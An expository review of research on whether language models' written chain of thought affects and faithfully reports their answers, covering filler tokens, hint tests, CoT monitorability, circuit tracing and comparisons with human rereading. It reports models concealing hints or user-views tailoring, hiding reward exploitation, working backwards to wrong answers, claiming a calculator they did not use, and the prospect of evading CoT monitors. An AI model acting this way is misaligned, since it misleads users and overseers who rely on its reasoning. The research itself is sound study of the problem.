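Filler tokens can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't work on the question while processing them. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, so the computation at those tokens couldn't depend on the numbers in the question. The filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed where later tokens attended, or shifted their positions in a helpful way.

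Brauer and colleagues have better evidence that the model really was computing in their tasks. They used a logit lens, which takes vectors from lower layers and turns them into word scores using the network's final step. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the total wasn't, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

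To check that the answer depended on these vectors, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then replaced only the stored vectors of 100 dots with those from the other question. The text didn't change, since the dots were the same in both questions. The other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

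Position also mattered in the sums of two facts. Replacing the vectors of just the 12 dots where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the vectors of all the dots.

Their chains of equations may still be consistent with the claim that filler only helps with parallel work, even though the steps are sequential. In one, the model has to find 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. It has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, and each number depends on the one before. But a chain this short fits within the 60 or so layers of a single forward pass, so the dots may just give the network more columns in which to complete each step.

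The lens readings fit this explanation. Without filler, the intermediate numbers appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote its steps out, each number appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't establish that the two use different algorithms.

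### Unreadable tokens that carry results

Researchers have also built tokens that, unlike filler, carry content that helps the model but means nothing to a human reader. The model feeds the final layer's output vector at one position directly into the next position as input, instead of choosing a word. These "continuous thoughts" can lengthen a chain of dependent steps just as written words can.

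Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to compute the parity of ten bits hidden among twenty. They started with easy cases and added one continuous thought each time they made the problem harder. The model stayed almost perfectly accurate through all 20 stages. A model trained on the same stages without thoughts steadily lost accuracy, and one trained with neither the stages nor the thoughts stayed at 50%. The model evidently needed the thoughts, even though training rewarded only the final answer and not what the thoughts contained.

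A model may also use such tokens for fewer steps than they allow. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model with six continuous thoughts to repeatedly multiply the current result by the next input number, add 1 and take the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the results are 14 and then 7.

The intermediate results were readable in the thoughts for two or three operations, but for four or more, usually only the last one or two were. In the two-operation case, accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position couldn't attend to the thoughts or the markers around them.

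Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the input affects the answer. If one of the inputs is 25, for instance, the product leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the previous result was odd or even. The model can then often ignore the beginning of the list. When they divided by a prime number, so that information was rarely lost this way, accuracy dropped and the signs of step-by-step computation mostly disappeared.

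### Changing what the reasoning says

A direct way to test whether the content of ordinary written reasoning matters is to change it. Lanham and colleagues did this in three ways, using the same 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of questions. The reasoning was short, averaging four sentences.

In the first test, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The truncation score in the table is roughly the share of cuts after which the answer differed from the one the model gave with its full reasoning. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The mistake score is roughly the share of these continuations that led to a different answer from the one the model gave with its original reasoning.

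| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the share owning at least four is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After a sentence that changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It could still look up the 24% in the question, but it continued from the mistake.

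On easy science questions, the reasoning hardly affected the answers, probably because the model could already answer without it. But the size of this effect didn't simply match the gain in accuracy. On logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about one point.

In the third test, a model that wasn't given the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. If the benefit had come from information hidden in the exact wording or punctuation, accuracy should have dropped.

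Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models also relied less on their reasoning in addition problems, and models relied on it more when the sums were longer. So a stronger model may not need a chain of thought that a weaker one does.

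Truncation shows whether a model *can* answer without the rest of its reasoning, but the model may do something different when it has the full reasoning. Liu's small models, for example, mostly copied the final number even though they could sometimes have worked it out themselves.

Later methods measure the effect of changing particular steps. Bogdan and colleagues replace a sentence and then let the model finish. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead corrupts one step in bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems and deletes everything after it, so the model has no later steps in which to correct the mistake. The study also looks for a "reasoning horizon", the point in the chain where a corrupted step influences the prediction most.

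### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

If a model can often answer without its reasoning, the answer may already be in the network when the reasoning starts. Zahedi and colleagues looked for it in Gemma-3-4B-it. In one example, they asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located and told the model to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", their lens already ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34.

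The experiment used 400 questions of four kinds and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. An answer can easily meet this test by chance, since each question has hundreds of combinations of layer and token. The control therefore applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer, such as another capital, using the highest-ranked one when there were several.

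| Kind of question | Correct answers | Readable with the logit lens | Readable with their other lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Several steps in a row (deduction or tracking a state) | 73 | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

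For the first three kinds, the gap between right and wrong answers is too large to be an accident of the test, so the model had evidently computed a good deal before it wrote anything. Larger models may do the same for much longer. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which the final answer could be read from the network's activity far earlier than a monitor could detect it in the written reasoning.

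This doesn't show that the written steps had no effect, because a word can be readable without being used. In the Dallas question, "Texas" is readable in both the Dallas column and the last column. Swapping the state in the last column produced the new state's capital for at most 8% of American pairs, far less often than the same swap in the city's column. For Dallas, swapping "Texas" for "California" in the last column made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The network had computed the capital from the copy of "Texas" in the Dallas column.

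The model might likewise leave the early "Canberra" unused and take its final answer from the steps it writes. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit anything in this part of their study, but they suggest replacing the early answer within the question's columns and checking whether the reasoning, the final answer or both change.

An early answer may also be only a first guess. The study kept only questions that the model got right, so it can't show how often a wrong answer was readable at first and then corrected by the reasoning. Even when the first guess is right, the reasoning could make the model more likely to keep it. In both cases the reasoning would contribute to the final answer, but a lens applied before the reasoning wouldn't detect that contribution.

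A lens can also miss an answer that is present. One of the two lenses worked poorly on words with many meanings, such as "flat", even in the columns of the words themselves, so the ordering puzzles don't prove that the model started without an answer. But neither lens found the right answer more often than a wrong one, and in these puzzles the right answer became readable only as the model wrote its final steps.

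## Does the written reasoning report what decided the answer?

A chain of thought can affect an answer without stating what decided it. Suppose a model chooses A on a multiple-choice question. When someone adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model writes three sentences in favour of B and chooses B, but doesn't mention the professor. If deleting the three sentences changes the answer back to A, the answer depends on them. But the model argued for B only because of the professor's opinion, and a reader couldn't learn that from the three sentences.

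Tests that cut off or corrupt the reasoning show only whether the answer depends on it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning states what decided the answer, so testing faithfulness requires knowing what decided the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for cases like the one with the professor in three small models: Gemma-3-4B-it and two from the Llama 3 family. They collected reasoning that the models had written in response to a hint but that didn't mention it. They then measured two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

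$$\text{direct effect}=p(q_h,r)-p(q,r)\qquad\text{indirect effect}=p(q,r_h)-p(q,r)$$

q is the plain question, q_h is the question with the hint, and r and r_h are the reasoning that the model wrote for each. The indirect effect measures how much replacing r with r_h changes the probability of an answer when the hint is not in the prompt. If the probability of B is 10% with r and 40% with r_h, the indirect effect is 30 percentage points.

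With the professor hint, the average indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every model on all three sets of questions, so the hint influenced the answer through text that never mentioned the hint. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. The arguments for B may not be what caused the indirect effect, because the reasoning may also have named B as the answer, and small models readily copy a stated conclusion.

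### The hint test

Most studies of faithfulness plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it:

1. Researchers ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the hint, or treats it as a reason for the answer.

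If a model switches on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, its rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before reasoning models were common. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they built biases into the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the sample answers. These biases systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

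In April 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

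Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active per token explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

How often the reasoning acknowledged the hint also depended on the kind of hint and the method of counting. The table shows the rates from two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledging the hint, and had three other models judge the rest.

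| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half of those cases Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as not relying on the professor's opinion. A reader would have learned that the hint existed but not how much it affected the answer.

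The counting method may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young also used more explicit hints, and the company serving the model may have updated it. With differences this large, readers can learn little about a model from a single percentage unless the studies being compared used the same hints and judge.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and an unsure model may change its answer whenever the prompt changes. With four options, about a third of such changes would land on the hinted answer by chance. Reasoning that didn't credit the hint would then be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful.

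A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the answers may just be too short to repeat much of the reasoning.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

Arav Dhoot repeated the test in 2026 on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*. He used difficult science questions that each model had already answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so a switch to the wrong answer was less likely to be a guess. He measured how often a model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it gave the same wrong answer without a hint.

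The result was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI provides only a summary of the model's reasoning, which could leave out a hint mentioned in the full reasoning.

These hints all point to one option in a multiple-choice question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to how people use AI agents. They gave 15 open models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The context contained evidence of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. The same text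 appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a tool.

Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned them. They combined two rates:

$$\text{unrecorded tailoring}=F\times(1-V)$$

F is the share of answers that follow the user's views, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow them. The share of all answers that follow the user's views without recording that decision is therefore F × (1 − V). If half the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The calculation includes only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, so the cue probably, though not certainly, caused the answer.

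All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Difficulty in understanding the cues doesn't fully explain this. In the 11 models that also rated the cues, having to infer the user's views still made a difference when the cues compared were rated about equally clear. Asking models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models, but in four of those, the gap narrowed mostly because the models recorded the decision less often for user messages.

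The same study suggests that reading the reasoning helps only a little in detecting tailored answers. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave a tailored answer a higher suspicion score than an untailored one in 71% to 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Access to the reasoning accounted for only 1 to 2 points of this when the cue was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning in every condition.

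How faithful a model seems may also depend on the task. In Young and Dhoot's tests, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss was among the models that most often acknowledged hints. But when the cue was the user's views, the gpt-oss models often followed it and seldom stated in their reasoning that they had decided to do so.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network combines many influences at once, and a short text can't list them all. If a model leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, they reason, it should mention the hint in at least some attempts. They therefore had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint:

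$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, and c is how many of those mention the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was an answer key in a tag or a black square beside the correct option, more attempts barely helped any of the three models.

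This measure makes a low rate of mentioning the hint look high. If 40 attempts switch to the hinted answer and only 4 mention the hint, someone who reads one of those attempts has a 10% chance of learning about the hint, but faithful@16 is 88%. The measure also rises with k whenever at least one attempt mentions the hint, so we can't use the rise to tell selective reporting from occasional honesty.

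A stronger version of the objection is that a hint that gives the answer outright takes no reasoning to use. When the model writes its answer, attention can bring the letter straight from the prompt, so the written reasoning doesn't have to contain it. When the hint was an answer key in a tag, Zaman and Srivastava usually measured a larger direct effect than indirect effect. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps R1 didn't need the helpful hints because it could solve the puzzles itself.

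Leaving out the hint is therefore poor evidence that a model is hiding something. But the reasoning still gives readers the wrong idea of why the model chose its answer, especially if the other reasons it gives wouldn't have been enough without the hint. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) makes this point about medicine and law, where people may rely on such explanations.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that adding a hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The text may then look like a derivation although the answer depends much less on its steps.

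METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* thinking of chain of thought more as a tool that the model uses for difficult tasks than as an account of its reasoning. On this view, omitting an easy hint matters less than omitting work that the model couldn't do without writing it down.

### Hints that take work to use

If models leave out hints because using them takes no reasoning, then hints that take some work to use should appear more often in the written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues found this in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot tested it on the 11 models he studied. One of his hints numbers the answer letters from A = 0 and says the correct one is (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

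With hints like this, the rate at which models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint dropped almost to the rate at which they gave that answer with no hint. The largest difference was 5 percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. When models did follow the hint, they usually worked it out in their written reasoning.

Dhoot acknowledges two possible causes for the drop. The models may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or they may have been less willing to follow one that took effort. He therefore measured how much better each model decoded hints with written reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers immediately, whereas gpt-oss-120b could decode almost nothing without writing. But even when models could decode a hint silently, they often wrote out their reasoning anyway, and they concealed the hint in fewer than 30%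 of the cases in which they followed it.

Written reasoning can also weaken a hint's influence. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a user told the open model Tulu 3 "I think the answer is X" on questions that it could answer correctly on its own. After the model's last stage of training, reasoning before answering cut the share of arithmetic questions on which it gave in from 90% to 1%. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 96% to 65%. Working out a sum gives the model a result to compare with the suggestion, while writing about a half-remembered fact may not. The study also ran a keyword search on 109 pieces of reasoning in which Tulu or another open model gave in on a knowledge question. The search flagged two, and neither referred to the user's suggestion.

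### When the model has to write its reasoning down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that some tasks force a model to put part of its reasoning into words. A result can return to the lower layers only through a written token, so a model has to write down intermediate results if a task takes more dependent steps than its layers can handle. People or software can then check these results for signs of planned misbehaviour.

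The argument depends on three conditions. First, the task must require a long series of dependent steps, and some harmful actions may not. Second, the written words must mean what they seem to mean. Korbak and colleagues expect this of current models because the models learned from human text, but they warn that training only for correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable language. Training the reasoning to look acceptable could also make it less informative. Third, the model must pass on its results as words, which models with continuous thoughts don't need to do.

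Even when all of this holds, the model only has to write down the results it needs for later steps. A model planning a theft might have to write out its calculations but not its reason for making them. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while its harmful reasoning stays inside the network. They therefore distinguish between models needing to write their reasoning down and tending to do so. Much of the openness in Dhoot's experiments reflects a tendency, which could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

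How much a model could do without writing depends on its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can carry out without readable intermediate steps. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported upper limits on this depth for the company's Gemma 3 models (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). Sheffield, Westover and colleagues developed a related measure that researchers can calculate from a model's design before training (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). They found that this measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models over recent years.

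That growth supports the argument, but the measures give only an upper limit on what a network could do, and don't show which tasks fall within it. Tracking the ball under the cups can look like a very long task to a person, yet a wide enough network may not need to write anything to do it.

### Three ways to produce written arithmetic

Hint tests compare a model's words with its answers. Circuit tracing instead tries to find what happened inside the network to produce an answer, by linking features in the network's vectors into a graph from the prompt to the output.

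Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, describes three arithmetic cases:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| A simple problem | Steps leading to the answer | Matching steps |
| A harder problem | That it had used a calculator | A guess, which was wrong |
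| The harder problem with a proposed answer to check | Steps supporting the proposed answer, which was wrong | Work backwards from the proposed answer |

Working backwards means choosing intermediate results that lead to the answer already given. For example, if the last step of a problem multiplies a cosine by 5 and the user proposes 4 as the answer, a model could write that the cosine is 0.8 without calculating it. The steps would still fit together, so a reader could find the problem only by recalculating the cosine.

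According to Anthropic, these graphs show only "a part of what happens" when Claude responds to the prompts studied. This matters less for the proposed answer, where the researchers found a route from the user's number to the intermediate result, which is direct evidence that the model used that number. It matters more for the conclusion that the model guessed, which depends partly on not finding a calculation that the graph could have missed. Three examples from one model also can't show how often models calculate, guess or work backwards.

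### When a model writes that it re-read something

Reasoning traces often include claims like "I re-read the question and the numbers are correct", which resemble the calculator claim in the second case. Such a claim may be wrong. The model generates it one token at a time, like any other sentence, and its training text contains many similar sentences by people who really had checked.

Whether a model's statement that it is re-reading the question is true also depends on what "re-reading" means. If it means looking up the question in the cache, the statement is true whenever the question is cached. If it means restating the question, a reader can check the trace for the restatement. If it means returning selectively to particular details, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model did so.

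A variant of the hint test could check whether a model returns to the question when it writes that it has. Researchers could delete the question from the cache partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If it still wrote that it had re-read the question just as often, those statements would not be evidence that it had. Researchers could also plant a copying error in the reasoning, such as 20% where the question gives 24%, and count how often the model corrects it after writing that it has checked. For comparison, the model would also continue from the same error after a sentence of similar length that doesn't mention checking. If the statement about checking reflects a real return to the question, corrections should be more common after it than after the control sentence.

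Reports that a model gives after it has finished answering need at least as much caution. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning telling the models to leave out something a reader would expect, such as Einstein. Some of the reasons given for the omission were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were mild, such as the claim that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The inserted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but their later reports didn't acknowledge its influence.

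The prefilled-word experiment with Claude suggests that a model's reports about its own processing can draw on stored vectors, but not reliably. If a service removes the reasoning before a user asks "Did you re-read the question?", the model can base its answer only on the conversation.

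## How far does the comparison with a person using a scratchpad hold?

A model's reasoning looks like a person's working on paper, so it seems natural to ask the model whether it re-read the question. The comparison goes back at least to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), which called the text a model writes before its answer a "scratchpad".

Large models of the time could write simple programs but often couldn't predict what those programs would output. Nye and colleagues suspected that this was partly because a model had to do the whole calculation in one forward pass, using the same number of layers however hard the problem was. So they trained models to write out the steps before giving the answer.

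To add 29 and 57, for example, the model adds 9 and 7, then writes 6 and a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8. Each line repeats the digits still to be added and the result so far, so the model needs little besides the previous line to write the next one. The scratchpad also lets the model start with the units, as a person would. A model that answers at once has to write the 8 of 86 first, although that digit depends on the carry from 9 + 7.

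Nye and colleagues expected a scratchpad to help in several ways. The model could spend more computation on harder problems, and it could store intermediate results in the text and attend to them later. Writing each result as a definite token should keep small errors from building up. Researchers could also read the steps to look for common mistakes. Of these benefits, only the storage of results involves going back to earlier text, which Nye and colleagues say the model does through attention.

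Models trained to add numbers of up to eight digits failed completely on nine- and ten-digit numbers without a scratchpad. When they used a scratchpad, larger models did better, up to a billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on other tasks.

| Task | Model | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 137 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 8 billion parameters, trained on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |
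| Synthetic Python programs | About 137 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python programs | About 137 billion parameters, trained on the task | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs from a coding benchmark | About 137 billion parameters, trained on only 374 tasks | 10% | 5% |

The 26.5% figure includes answers given under the wrong variable name, and it would be near zero under strict scoring. The last row shows that a scratchpad can also make results worse when the model has had little practice with it.

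These experiments compare models with and without written steps, so they don't show that a model uses those steps the way a person does. The steps resemble school arithmetic because the training examples did.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as "persistent working memory" and contrasts it with chain of thought, where intermediate results appear in sequence but nothing manages them. In a transformer, both leave tokens in the same cache, so they differ in how the text is organised.

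### 47 × 86 on paper and in a model

Suppose a person and a model both write the same three lines to multiply 47 by 86.

| Line | What the person looks at | What the model has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 6 = 282 | The 47 and the 6 | The 47 and the 6 |
| 47 × 80 = 3,760 | The 47 and the 8 | The 47 and the 8, and the fact that the 8 stands for 80 |
| 282 + 3,760 = 4,042 | The two results, one column at a time | Both results |

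For the first line, the person multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, writes 2 and carries 4. They then multiply 4 by 6 to get 24 and add the carry to get 28. The multiplication facts come from long-term memory in the person and from the trained weights in the model.

The second line doesn't need the 282, so the person can ignore it. The model's heads still give it at least a little weight.

By the third line, neither the person nor the model needs the original problem, because all that remains is to add 282 and 3760. The person works from the right, one column at a time. They add 2 and 0 to get 2, then 8 and 6 to get 14, so they write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 7 + 1 is 10, so they write 0 and carry 1, and 3 + 1 is 4. A model that writes the answer, 4042, one digit at a time from the left has to begin with the 4 in the thousands column. That digit is 4 only because the hundreds column carries, which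 it does only because the tens column carries too. The model therefore needs digits from several columns before it can write anything.

The arithmetic requires this if the model uses the written lines to compute the answer, but a particular model may not need them. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, several models could often multiply even four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Such a model could write 282 as an intermediate step even though it had already computed the answer.

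### How often people look back

A reader's eyes move in jumps and take in text only during the pauses between them. Most jumps go forward, typically by seven to nine characters. Researchers call the backward ones regressions. *Eye Movements in Reading*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, puts regressions at 10% to 15% of jumps, and *The Information Gathering Framework* gives a range of about 5% to 20%.

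Researchers don't agree on what triggers readers' eyes to move backward (regressions). The eyes may have jumped too far, the reader may have failed to identify a word, or the sentence may have stopped making sense. *Regressions during Reading* illustrates the leading explanation for long regressions with a sentence about a fisherman "looking for the bass that the guitarist had dropped in the lake". A reader who first took the bass for a fish goes back and reinterprets the word, whereas a network can't revise the vectors it has already stored.

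A rival explanation is that readers' long backward eye movements aren't aimed at a particular word and mostly give them more time. The same uncertainty exists for models, since filler tokens can sometimes improve an answer without adding content.

Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014), in *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, tested how well people understand text when they can't reread it. People read normally some of the time, and the rest of the time a trailing mask replaced each word with a row of x's as soon as their eyes had moved past it. They understood less with the mask. Schotter and colleagues conclude that looking back at earlier words (regressions) helps people understand what they read, and they question speed-reading apps that show one word at a time.

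The experiment included garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misinterpret them at first. "Because Ed drinks vodka is everywhere in the house" is an example from *Regressions during Reading*. But as *Processing Information During Regressions* points out, the mask had a similar effect on ordinary sentences. The result therefore doesn't show that regressions specifically help people recover from a misreading. Words turning into x's may also have distracted readers.

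Like attention masking and eviction, the trailing mask puts earlier text out of reach to see what gets worse. But it removes less, because a reader who can't go back to a word may still remember it. A model's cache serves as both the page and the memory of the page, so blocking attention to a word removes both, except for information about it stored at other tokens. If masking harms a model's answer, this suggests that the model needed its stored vectors for the text, but doesn't show that it had been going back to the text itself.

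A model generating text normally is in something like the trailing-mask condition, where a reader cannot go back to earlier words. The closest equivalent to letting a reader go back is to give the model a second copy of the text.

### Choosing to look back

Readers partly control their re-reading. In *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, Weiss and Kretzschmar (2018) found that people re-read differently when a task required more understanding, but did not change how they read the text the first time.

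People also differ in how often they re-read. *Regressive Saccades During Reading* describes a study by Hyönä and colleagues that divided competent readers into four groups, only one of which often went back to earlier text. That group seemed to write the best summaries and had the highest working memory span, so frequent re-reading isn't simply a way to make up for a poor memory.

A person who rereads a text sees whatever is on the page now. In *Word difficulty determines the accuracy of regressive saccades in reading*, participants read a sentence, then returned to one word and judged whether its spelling was correct. For half the words, the researchers had changed a letter after the first reading, for example turning the German word "Arbeit" into "Arteit". Participants detected errors with an average accuracy of 97%.

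If someone changed a word in the displayed text but left the cache as it was, the model would continue as if the word were unchanged, because it looks up earlier context in the cache. The edit would affect the output only if the software ran the altered text through the network.

### What writing things down does for people

*On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) uses the term "epistemic action" for a physical action whose main purpose is to make thinking easier. Such an action can reduce how much a person has to remember, how many mental steps they need, or how likely they are to make a mistake. Writing down intermediate results in arithmetic is an example.

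Kirsh and Maglio's own evidence comes from Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. A player can rotate a shape on the screen by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. They estimate that rotating it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot study with three players. Players also rotated shapes that had only partly appeared, which revealed the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

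Nye and colleagues expected models to gain in memory and accuracy too, but the saving in steps applies less well to them. Rotating a shape on the screen replaces slow mental work with a faster movement. A model that writes out its steps does more computation in total, because every token takes another forward pass. Nye and colleagues write in a workshop abstract that the model has to predict many more tokens, but each prediction is easier. Rotating a half-hidden shape also reveals something new about the outside world, which writing can't do.

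Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using physical action to reduce mental demands. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, covers what leads people to do this and how it affects their thinking. A University of Waterloo news article about the review lists pen and paper, hand gestures and the internet among the aids people use.

People who rely on notes can be misled when the notes are wrong. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports that participants rarely noticed when items were inserted into information they had stored outside their heads, and that they often came to remember those items as genuine. Models can accept errors just as readily. The model Lanham and colleagues tested continued from a planted mistake. Claude models usually disowned the word "bread" in Lindsey's experiment, but an unrelated word is much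 easier to spot than a wrong number in a calculation.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that written notes can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there. Inga, who also wants to go, remembers the address.

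Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto before he looks it up, because his notebook guides his actions just as memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there instead.

They list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
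- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He wrote the information down because he had accepted it.

They are less sure that a belief requires the last of these, and leave open whether Otto would believe something another person had slipped into the notebook.

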